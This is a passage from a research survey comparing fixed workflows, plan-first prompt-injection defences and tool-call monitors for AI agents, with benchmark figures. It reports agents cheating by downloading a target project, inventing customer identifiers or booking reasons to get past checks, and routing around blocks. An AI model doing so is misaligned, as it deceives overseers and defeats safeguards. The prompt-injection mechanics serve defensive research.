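The researchers tested COVENANT on 120 cases: 15 on price rules from the benchmark GuideBench, 71 from ToolSandbox, and 34 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. They combined five agent programs (a plain prompt, ReAct, Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent) with five models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.7-Code, MiniMax-M2.7, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2). Each of the 25 pairings ran every case once without COVENANT and once with it.

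With COVENANT, success rose from 43.2% (1,296 of 3,000 runs) to 73.1% (2,193 runs). It rose in every pairing of agent and model, by between 10 and 38 percentage points, and the best pairing, Hermes Agent with GLM-5.1, went from 50% to 83.3%. In 1,081 cases the agent succeeded only with COVENANT, but in 184 it succeeded only without it. Agents using COVENANT therefore failed about one in seven of the tasks they had completed alone.

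These completion rates come from each benchmark's own test. To measure compliance, the researchers had GLM-5.1 read the failed runs and judge whether a departure from the procedure explained the failure. Failures it attributed to departures fell from 51.0% to 22.6% of all runs. Because GLM-5.1 read only failed runs, the study doesn't show how often agents departed from the procedure and still passed.

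A smaller test suggests why agents stray from procedures when they work alone. Wang and colleagues gave a ReAct agent with GLM-5.1 procedures with increasing numbers of branches. It followed the correct path in 80% of cases with two branches and in 25% with ten. Independent errors would produce nearly the same decline, since an agent that gets two decisions right 80% of the time should get ten right 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. With only 20 cases per level, the difference between 33% and 25% could easily be chance. A modest error rate at each branch is therefore enough to make a model fail at long procedures, even if their length doesn't confuse it.

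### What the ablation isolates

To find out which part of COVENANT helps, the researchers ran four versions of Claude Code with GLM-5.1 on 85 of the cases:

| Control over the agent | Cases solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 40.00% |
| The program offers every action whose preconditions hold, and the agent chooses | 36 | 42.35% |
| The program chooses the next step from the graph | 60 | 70.59% |
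| The program also checks each result and asks for repairs | 63 | 74.12% |

When the agent was offered all the actions whose preconditions held, which is close to enforcing ordering rules, it solved only two more cases than with no control. It solved another 24 when the program chose the next step. On these tasks, then, the agent mostly needed to be told what to do next and gained little from being kept from forbidden steps.

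Wang and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the comparison. The four versions come from two different states of the code, so other changes may have contributed. The three extra cases from checking results are also doubtful, because the checks slightly lowered the success rate across all 120 cases.

### The airline tasks

COVENANT made agents less successful in only one of seven scenarios, airline reservations, where their success rate fell by 4 percentage points. Five tasks account for 62 of the 73 airline runs that succeeded only without COVENANT. In one of these tasks, the customer wanted to cancel every qualifying reservation that had only one passenger, and 24 of the 25 pairings did worse under COVENANT. Agents under COVENANT often cancelled one reservation and moved on without cancelling the rest.

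COVENANT's trees contain sequences, steps and two-way branches but no loops, so the graph could not express "repeat until none are left", and any repetition has to happen inside a single step. The airline graph also left out some conditions under which the policy calls for a refusal or a transfer to a human. With control, the agents kept to the path more faithfully but completed less of the task. Failures due to a wrong path fell from 5.75% to 3.25% of airline runs, while failures due to a badly executed step rose from 28.75% to 36.75%.

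### What else changed with COVENANT

Each pairing used the same model, but COVENANT used more computation than the agent alone. It made 11.26 model calls per case instead of 8.94 (1.26 times as many) and took 360 seconds instead of 145 (2.48 times as long). The study doesn't include an uncontrolled agent with the same budget, which could have checked its own work or tried again.

The programs that connected COVENANT to the benchmarks may matter more. They corrected the format of arguments and repaired proposed calls in ways specific to each benchmark. The second-largest gain, 47 points, came in the scenario that tests whether an agent writes arguments in the format a tool requires. The researchers also generated the graphs during development and then froze them. Some of the 29.9-point improvement therefore probably comes from fitting the system to these benchmarks, and a company that used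 COVENANT with its own manual might see a smaller improvement.

### FlowAgent: leaving room for interruptions

A customer booking a hospital appointment may change hospitals halfway through, skip a question or ask about something unrelated. A workflow written as a rigid graph needs an extra arrow for each of these detours. In *FLOWAGENT*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the procedure binding without having to draw an arrow for every detour.

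FlowAgent describes a workflow in two layers. The first lists the steps and their preconditions. For example, the agent must search for free slots before it registers an appointment, and it must check that the hospital and department exist before it searches. Answering an unrelated question has no precondition, so the agent can do it at any time. The second layer describes the normal procedure in a mixture of ordinary language and code, as guidance for the model. Before each decision, a controller identifies the unavailable steps for the model. If the model chooses one anyway, a second controller rejects the choice.

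Shi and colleagues compared FlowAgent with ReAct agents whose prompts contained the workflow as text, code or a flowchart. They used two old models, GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates. For ReAct, it gives the best result of the three versions in each case.

| Dataset | Ordinary conversations: ReAct / FlowAgent | With interruptions: ReAct / FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | 62.5% / 67.7% | 18.2% / 32.0% |
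| STAR | 40.2% / 42.8% | 5.2% / 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% / 32.8% | 4.0% / 7.2% |

FlowAgent did better than plain ReAct except on ordinary SGD conversations. With Qwen2-72B, it did better in all six comparisons. The researchers describe its decline under interruptions as slight. That fits the share of subtasks completed, which fell from 85% to 75% for GPT-4o on the in-house data, but not the success rate, which fell by more than half.

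In a further test with interruptions, Shi and colleagues removed the controllers one after another. Removing the controller that rejects forbidden choices lowered success on the in-house data from 57.3% to 55.7%, and also removing the one that gives advance warnings lowered it to 43.8%. The pattern was the same on STAR, but on SGD the rejections mattered more. So on two of the three datasets the agent benefited mainly from being told its options beforehand, much as MENTOR's agents benefited from suggestions.

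When COVENANT's developers ran FlowAgent on their 120 cases with five newer models, it solved 26% on average, compared with 43% for the uncontrolled agents. This is weak evidence against FlowAgent, because they had to adapt it to unfamiliar benchmarks and were comparing it with their own system. But the result does suggest that a workflow that fits the task badly can make a capable agent worse.

### What companies deploy

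The best evidence on what teams do in practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026, first released in December 2025). They interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had deployed systems. In 16 of the 20 case studies, engineers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval decides how to do each task, but it must always look up the patient's coverage, then review medical necessity, then identify risks.

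The teams gave reliability as their main reason for using fixed workflows. A predefined sequence is easier to control, keeps the system stable, and gives a human expert fixed points to review the work. Many teams were also adapting an existing business process. Some developers fix the plan for security, so that text the agent reads later can't redirect it. Only one case allowed unconstrained exploration, in an isolated environment with automated tests before any change went live. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five.

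The study didn't compare workflows with agents that chose their own steps on the same job, so these figures show what teams trusted rather than what works best. Pan and colleagues also recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. They collected their data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, so the share of predefined workflows may well be lower now.

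The interviews also show that fixed workflows can make it harder to upgrade models. Engineers tune prompts and workflows to a particular model's behaviour, and a newer model can break them, so some teams keep an old model running beside the new one. A company can upgrade to a stronger model and see no improvement, or even a decline, until it rebuilds the workflow.

### Coding agents: from Agentless to open loops

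Software engineering is the clearest case of a move away from fixed workflows. *Agentless* (2024) split bug fixing into three phases: finding the relevant code, writing a repair, and validating the result. The model could not plan or use tools on its own. In July 2024, Agentless had the best result of any open-source system on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, and it cost less than the agents it beat.

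Later systems kept parts of the design. *PatchPilot* (2025) also narrowed its search from files to functions to lines, because this was more stable than asking for the lines directly, but it added search tools and a review step. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained and tested a model using a simplified version of the three phases, with fewer search steps so that the model could devote more of its reasoning to the repair.

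The strongest coding agents now choose their own steps. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports October 2026 results on 642 longer tasks from real software projects. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 solved 97.5% in mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. The weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%. These scores leave almost no room for a fixed workflow to improve the best agents' results on these tasks. The projects and their fixes were public before the models were trained, so the models may have solved some tasks partly from memory.

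These agents could take actions in any order, but during a run they could connect only to the model provider's address. The graders applied each finished patch to a clean copy of the project. In 25 of 642 runs without the network restriction, Claude Opus 5 had downloaded the project it was supposed to repair. The restriction, an allowlist with one entry, stopped this cheating without prescribing any steps.

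Dan and colleagues also ran three models in three scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is the program that runs a model's loop and supplies its tools. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded. However, all three scaffolds let the model choose its steps, so this result is weak evidence about fixed workflows.

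Older results on SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the original benchmark, seem to show the benefit of an elaborate scaffold shrinking as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects these success rates:

| Model | Minimal scaffold (mini-SWE-agent) | Developer's own scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 points |
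| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 points |

The trend has several possible explanations, because the developers' scaffolds are closed and the number of retries and the reasoning settings differ between sources. Extra tools and retries also aren't the same as a fixed order of steps. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, makes no benchmark comparisons because scores mix the effect of a scaffold's design with those of the model, the prompts and the limits on steps and cost.

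### Experiments that hold the model fixed

A fairer test runs the same model with different amounts of structure. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this with five models on general research questions, and preregistered the prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. One scaffold, ReAct, left each step to the model. Another had the model write a plan and then carry it out. A third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

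On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold narrowed as the Claude models got stronger, as predicted. It was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three, answered 56% of the harder questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. On the easier questions, Haiku 4.5 scored lowest (22.6%) when it had to write a plan first, possibly because a weak model writes bad plans and then has to follow them.

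The 28-point gap is hard to interpret for several reasons. The ReAct agents had a different web tool and no text editor, so the tools differed as well as the structure. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, which might have supplied some of the planning that the scaffolds added. The figures also exclude runs affected by a software fault, most of which were structured Claude runs. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus 4.7 is 14 points. GPT-5.5, which the fault didn't affect, had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions. In every scaffold the model wrote the plan itself, so none was a fixed workflow like COVENANT's.

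A workflow's specific requirements can matter more than how much structure it imposes. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 choose 10,000 training examples for an image-and-text model from a pool of 665,000. Each session allowed ten attempts, and the score was the trained model's average on eight benchmarks.

| Guidance | Mean score | Best score |
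|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Required: state evidence and a hypothesis before each change | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Required: adapt a published method at each attempt | 34.0 | 34.9 |

Optional advice hardly changed the results. Of the two compulsory procedures, one produced the best score and the other lowered the average. The agent had mostly been adjusting the proportions of its data sources, and the first procedure pushed it to try new approaches by requiring it to adapt a published method. Results under that procedure were still unpredictable, with scores from 32.6 to 34.9. Kang and colleagues note that the compulsory procedures combined several requirements, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

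Structure can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best scaffold, it scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 on all four. The gains were greatest where the reasoning could be turned into fixed code. But GPT-5.4 had no scaffold in this comparison, and it might have gained just as much from one.

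COVENANT's results offer one more check, because five models of different ability used the same graphs. These are averages over the five agent programs, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Alone | With COVENANT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 36.3% | 64.7% | 28.3 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.5% | 66.2% | 27.7 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.7% | 79.7% | 33.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 47.2% | 73.3% | 26.2 points |
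| GLM-5.2 | 47.3% | 81.7% | 34.3 points |

The better models gained no less than the weaker ones. But all five failed more than half the cases on their own, so the table covers a narrow range of ability and can't show what happens to a model that already solves 95% of cases.

The claim that fixed workflows lose their value as models improve is therefore well supported only where agents have almost no room to improve, as in the coding tasks. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, still treats the link between a scaffold's complexity and its success with the same model as a hypothesis to test. Researchers also disagree about whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings reversed, while Starace cites one of 33 scaffolds in which they stayed stable.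 None of these studies ran a decisive experiment, which would test one of the strongest current models in both a fixed workflow and a free loop, with the same tools, reasoning settings and token budget.

### When the stages are known in advance

Fixed stages make most sense when the subject dictates them. Customs officers assign each product a tariff code by choosing a chapter, then a heading, then a subheading, and legal notes at each level can overrule the obvious choice. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a six-stage workflow around this hierarchy in *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification*. A model that answers in one go often files a self-adhesive phone-screen film under "other articles of plastics", although the tariff has a more specific heading for self-adhesive plastic film. The workflow gives the model the relevant notes before the model ranks the candidates.

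With Qwen3.6-plus, the workflow matched the benchmark's six-digit code for 64.2% of 632 products. A much smaller model in the same workflow gave the same six-digit code as Qwen3.6-plus for 77.4% of them. Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest that the workflow reduces the need for a powerful model. However, the two models can agree on a wrong code, so the 77.4% doesn't measure the smaller model's accuracy. They also didn't test either model as an agent free to choose its own steps.

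Their error analysis shows a benefit and a drawback of the fixed workflow. Because every stage leaves a record, they could trace all 158 wrong four-digit headings to a particular stage. In 54 of them, the first search had missed the right heading or a later stage had discarded it. The workflow never repeats the search, so even a perfect model at the final stage could not have recovered those headings.

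## What is lost when the plan is fixed before the agent reads outside data?

An agent that reads emails and web pages takes in text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions. The model receives this text in the same form as the user's request and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Researchers call these planted instructions prompt injection. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a Gray Swan test in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed planted instructions, with attacks succeeding 0.5% to 8.5% of the time.

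One defence is to fix the sequence of actions before the agent reads any outside data. A model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a program carries it out. Unlike a workflow graph, which an organisation draws once for many cases, this plan is new for each request. Once the plan is finished, the agent can't add a step because of an email it reads, even if the email gives a good reason for one.

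### Measuring completed tasks and resisted attacks

Most measurements of this trade-off use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 21 in the chat service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a file. For the security tests, the researchers pair each task with attackers' goals from the same setting and plant the attacker's text in data the agent will read. The first version had 629 such pairs, and a later one has 949.

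AgentDojo reports three figures:

- the completion rate without any attack
- the completion rate under attack
- the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal was met

Ordinary code computes all three from the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts, so these are outcome checks. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might mislead it too.

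### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, presented in 2025, splits the agent into two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it with an example in which the user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. A simplified version of the plan is:

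```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes this short program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the channel.
2. The interpreter runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to understand some text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, here an email address.
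4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable, together with a label that records where it came from and who may see it. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the operator examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A planted message asking the agent to delete files would have no effect, because no line of the program deletes files. But a planted message could still cause the reader to return the wrong address, which is why CaMeL needs the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reproduces this labeling in a small formal language, where an address from an untrusted email remains untrusted after the reader extracts it.

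A sample policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids messages to untrusted recipients. It would refuse the plan above even if Bob had posted the correct address himself, which would be a false block.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL brings successful attacks close to zero. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, reduce task completion by up to 30%.

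### How labels spread

In August 2026, Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, presented a plan-first system with a stricter and more uniform set of rules. Each value *x* has two labels, a confidentiality level *C*(*x*) and a trust level *I*(*x*). If each has just two levels, public or private and untrusted or trusted, a value computed from *x* and *y* gets

*C* = max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)) and *I* = min(*I*(*x*), *I*(*y*))

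The result is as private as its most private source and as untrusted as its least trusted one. Each tool has a maximum confidentiality and a minimum trust for its inputs, and SPA allows a call only if

*C*(inputs) ≤ *C*<sub>tool</sub> and *I*(inputs) ≥ *I*<sub>tool</sub>

The first condition keeps private data from reaching, say, a public website. The second keeps a stranger's text from steering a payment.

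Suppose an employee of the online shop asks an agent to refund whoever emailed about a broken lamp. The plan is to read the email, extract the order number, look up the order and refund the price. The order number is untrusted because it comes from an email. The price comes from the shop's own database, but it is also untrusted because the order number determines which price is looked up. If `issue_refund` requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects the plan. If the employee types the order number into the request, SPA can accept it.

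A decision also passes on the label of the data it depends on. If the plan contains "if the email mentions damage, issue the refund", the refund gets the email's label even when the employee supplied the amount and the order number. SPA checks these flows before it runs any tool and rejects the whole plan if any flow is forbidden.

### What the labels cost in SPA

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with one small model, gpt-5.4-nano, for both planning and reading.

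| Version of SPA | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan only | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| Fixed plan and labels | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

With the fixed plan alone, the attacker succeeded in four of 949 attempts, all in one banking task. Adding the labels stopped those four attacks but also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed from 51 to 27 out of 97, counting each task equally.

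Nearly all of this loss came from refusals. The share of trials that reached execution fell from about 81% without labels to about 37% with them. The rules rejected about 53% of trials with labels, typically because the plan passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted input.

The four-attack difference understates the value of the labels, because the test attack is mainly designed to make the agent take extra actions, which a fixed plan rules out by design. It rarely tests whether a false account number can end up in a step the user asked for, which is mostly what labels are meant to prevent.

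The experiment also doesn't show how many tasks failed because the planner couldn't look at the data first, since Girrens and Wang did not run the same model as an ordinary agent. The 53.0% already reflects any such failures.

### Tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the tasks that cause trouble. Let *D* be the set of possible contents of the user's accounts, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the contents are *d*. The task is data-independent if

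⋂<sub>*d* ∈ *D*</sub> *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the accounts contain. Otherwise it is data-dependent. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can pass them on without knowing what they say.

One data-dependent example is a request to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The agent should call `set_event` if it finds a meeting request and stop after reading if it doesn't, so no single list of calls is right for both cases.

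A plan with a branch can handle this. CaMeL and SPA both allow "if" in their plans, so the reader can answer yes or no and the interpreter can pick the branch. But under SPA's rules, everything in the branch inherits the email's untrusted label, so SPA rejects the plan if the calendar tool requires trusted inputs.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, takes a different approach. Its planner chooses one step at a time, but it sees the names of variables in place of untrusted text. For the meeting request, it would proceed as follows:

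1. It calls `read_emails` and receives variables that stand for the message bodies.
2. It asks a separate reader model whether there is a meeting request, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. It looks at that answer. If it is no, the planner stops.
4. If it is yes, it has the reader extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. It calls `set_event` with that variable, still without having seen the email.

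The operator has to accept that one yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email can influence the calendar. Costa and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a single bit is unlikely to carry a planted instruction. The version they tested on AgentDojo didn't restrict answers to yes or no, because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

If the request is "do whatever these three emails ask", an agent can't plan from the request alone, because the right actions depend on the emails' contents. One sender might want a meeting, another a file, and a third a form filled in on a website that first requires a login code. Nobody can write a branch for every possibility beforehand, and a yes-or-no answer isn't enough to choose the next step.

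Researchers disagree about how common such tasks are in AgentDojo. The classification by Costa and colleagues implies that about 20 of the 97 tasks are data-dependent, most of them in banking and Slack. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only six that need the agent to revise its plan. The counts probably differ because the definitions do. A task like the meeting request depends on the data, but it needs only a branch in the original plan.

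Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require replanning. For example, the agent may learn from a checkout page that it must log in before it can buy anything. They tested four older models in February 2026, and the table shows completion rates without any attack. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but it has a validator that can approve departures from it.

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | CaMeL |
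|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 36.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 11.7% | 0% |

An allowlist fixed in advance did little better than CaMeL. The agent chose its permitted tools from the request and lost access to the rest. It completed between 2% and 8% of tasks, because the list often left out tools that only became necessary later.

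CaMeL's scores of zero follow almost directly from the choice of tasks, so they don't predict its results in ordinary work. DRIFT's results are more informative. Allowing departures from the plan recovered more than half of the completed tasks for the three stronger models, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 37.8% without a defence.

### Counting requests for human approval

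Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that comparisons like these are unfair to the defences. An agent without labels is safe to deploy only if a person approves each consequential action, such as a payment. Benchmarks usually score that agent as if it could get unlimited approvals without penalty, but allow the defended agent none.

They therefore counted approvals on AgentDojo in February 2026. The ordinary agent asks for approval before every consequential action, while an agent with labels asks only when an action would break the rules. Each cell shows the completion rate with unlimited approvals, then the total approvals across all completed tasks, then the completion rate with no approvals.

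| Agent | o3-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 62.5% / 48.2 / 24.3% | 72.3% / 52.0 / 35.1% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 62.5% / 32.4 / 35.5% | 72.3% / 40.4 / 43.4% |
| FIDES | 64.3% / 18.8 / 50.1% | 78.9% / 41.3 / 57.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 69.8% / 16.4 / 59.1% | 80.0% / 7.3 / 72.7% |

With o3-mini, tracking the data's origin cut approvals by a factor of 1.5 in the ordinary agent and 2.6 in FIDES, while the task completion rate stayed about the same. The paper's headline range comes from these o3-mini results. With GPT-5, the factor was only about 1.3 for both, although FIDES also completed more tasks.

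PRUDENTIA, the paper's own system, gives the planner a list of which tools require trusted data and shows how the rules label what the planner has read so far. It also requires the planner to justify any decision to look at untrusted text. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, about as many as the ordinary agent completed with unlimited approvals.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of a single action. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent can then do all ten without asking again. But a user who endorses a bad email has approved everything in it.

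The approval counts are simulated, with no people making the decisions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would approve every request in a run that ends well. The extra planning also made PRUDENTIA with GPT-4o cost roughly four to ten times as much per task as the ordinary agent with labels, though never more than about six US cents on average.

*Bounded Agents* (August 2026) tests Muruaga's system, which doesn't fix a plan. The operator declares beforehand which kinds of action the task needs and which combinations are forbidden, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider. A monitor checks each call against these declarations and the session's history. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 949 AgentDojo pairs, completion under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points, from about 84% to 70%, when the system denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points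 with simulated approvals. Approval therefore recovered a little over a third of the loss, and the rest came from refusals that no approval could lift.

In a separate test with Claude Haiku 4.5, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the run to simulate a model that had already been fooled. The monitor let 18 of 609 attacks succeed, mostly because the attacker's call was of the same general kind as the user's task.

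### How much of the loss is avoidable

The share of data-dependent tasks roughly limits how much an agent's score can fall because its plan was fixed in advance. By Costa and colleagues' count, an agent that completed every data-independent task in AgentDojo and none of the others would score about 79%. SPA with labels completed 28% on the same equal weighting, so most of its shortfall has causes other than the fixed plan.

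SPA fails to complete some tasks because it holds all of a tool's arguments to the same standard, so a single untrusted argument blocks the call. FIDES, by contrast, can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing its text to come from a web search. Girrens and Wang themselves suggest that setting separate requirements for each argument could recover lost tasks.

SPA also calls the planner only once. If the plan breaks a rule, the task ends, because SPA's designers don't want a planner to keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. Nikolaou and colleagues let the model revise its plan at this stage. Their program translates a CaMeL plan into a finite-state machine, checks it against rules in temporal logic, and returns an example of any violation so the model can fix the plan. For instance, if a plan isolates a computer from the network without the required approval, the model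 can add the approval step. No tool has run yet, so revising the plan doesn't expose the planner to new outside text.

The number of tasks lost also depends on the model's ability. Costa and colleagues switched the rules off to measure the effect of hiding text in variables. FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points fewer with the reasoning model o1. GPT-4o often confused variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. Other failures were intended, such as those on banking tasks that told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and a better model should not remove them.

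PRUDENTIA scores 72.7% with GPT-5 and no human approval, close to the 79% limit. This result isn't directly comparable with SPA's, because PRUDENTIA uses a much stronger model and lets its planner choose when to read outside text. But it shows that an agent can keep untrusted text from steering consequential actions and still complete most AgentDojo tasks.

More elaborate plans can recover some of what is still lost. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a complete plan for operating a desktop computer before it sees the screen. The plan branches on a second model's answers to questions such as whether a cookie banner is visible. These plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run. Routine surprises such as cookie banners are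 easy to anticipate, but the design still kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs.

*Kaer* (2026) instead makes the plan less rigid, starting with a minimal plan and revising it only when a step fails. The agent responsible for that step must report the failure by choosing from a fixed set of templates, because a message in its own words might carry planted instructions. Any revised plan must pass all the policies again. The planner therefore receives a little information about what went wrong, much as the planner in FIDES receives a single yes or no.

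How much a company would lose by fixing plans in advance depends mainly on how many of its tasks need replanning. Six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo need it, as do all 60 in AgentDyn, but neither benchmark is based on a count of real office work.

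## How do path rules go wrong?

A monitor can perfectly enforce a rule that is wrong. The rule may forbid acceptable routes, permit harmful ones, differ in meaning from the policy it came from, or refer to tools that have since changed. Programs are good at finding contradictions and dead ends in rules before an agent starts work, but they can't determine whether a rule expresses what its owner wanted.

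### Rules that are too narrow

In January 2026, Anthropic advised developers not to test agents by checking for particular tool calls in a fixed order. Its engineers had found this "too rigid" because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. They said it is often better to grade what the agent produced.

Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend a strict check when a task is simple and has one best solution. For complex tasks, they tell developers to avoid "a rigid tool sequence" and use a looser check, such as a language model that judges whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

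Anthropic and Google still include some path checks in their examples. Anthropic's sample grader for a coding task requires the agent to read a file in the login code, edit a file and run the tests. One of Google's sample tests fails an agent that reports the current weather without searching the web. Such rules require a few necessary steps and let the agent choose the rest, so they exclude far fewer acceptable runs than a rule that prescribes the complete sequence.

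Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight task by using a policy loophole to the customer's advantage, and Anthropic cites this as an example of an unexpected solution. It is an odd example to use against path checks, because τ²-bench mainly grades the final database. The grader probably rejected an unexpected result rather than an unexpected sequence of steps.

Outcome checks can be too narrow. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed several such faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

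An agent may help a customer by using a loophole that the company wants closed. Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets, sells upgrades on any ticket, and allows changes to upgraded tickets. An agent that buys the upgrade and then changes the flight has followed every written rule. The airline may be happy to sell the upgrade, or it may have meant the ban to cover everyone who bought a cheap ticket. Nobody can tell which from the trace, so someone at the airline has to decide and then correct either the grader or the policy. Anthropic's guide tells developers to design tests that agents can't pass by "exploiting unintended loopholes".

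Both companies are writing about tests, where a rule that is too narrow produces a misleading score that someone reading the trace can correct later. But when a monitor enforces the same rule, the agent can't finish the work, as with the refund in run C. A workflow graph that leaves something out can do similar damage, as COVENANT's did on the airline tasks.

Anthropic suggests giving each test a reference solution that passes it, which proves that the task is solvable. If a capable model fails a task on all of many attempts, the fault is more likely to be in the task than in the model. Developers could similarly test a monitor's path rule before deployment on a few runs that it should permit.

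### Rules that are too loose

An agent can call the right tools in the right order and still give them the wrong arguments. SOP-Bench's scorer missed such errors when agents registered patients with details that didn't match the results of their own lookups. Anand and colleagues found these mismatches in 48% of the runs scored as successful for an unguarded Llama 3.1 8B and 68% of those for Qwen3-8B. A rule requiring the lookups before the registration would also have missed them. To catch them, a rule has to compare the submitted details with the lookup results.

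A rule that checks only the form of an argument can let a wrong value through. Anand and colleagues also tested Progent, a guard whose rules accepted economy, business or first as the travel class but didn't check whether the traveller was entitled to business class. When the booking tool rejected a booking with a message that business class needs an urgent reason, unguarded agents often made one up. Progent missed these made-up reasons too. A monitor can catch them only by comparing the stated reason with the user's original request.

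In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which enforcement blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Agents invented customer identifiers to get past authentication, or found other unsafe routes after a block. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

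Rules about tool names work best when each tool does one thing. The shop's `issue_refund` only moves money, so a rule about that name is a rule about refunds. A command line can read files, change them, start programs or contact other computers, so its name is almost no guide to what a call will do. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor of tool calls captures the agent's request but not everything that happens while the command runs.

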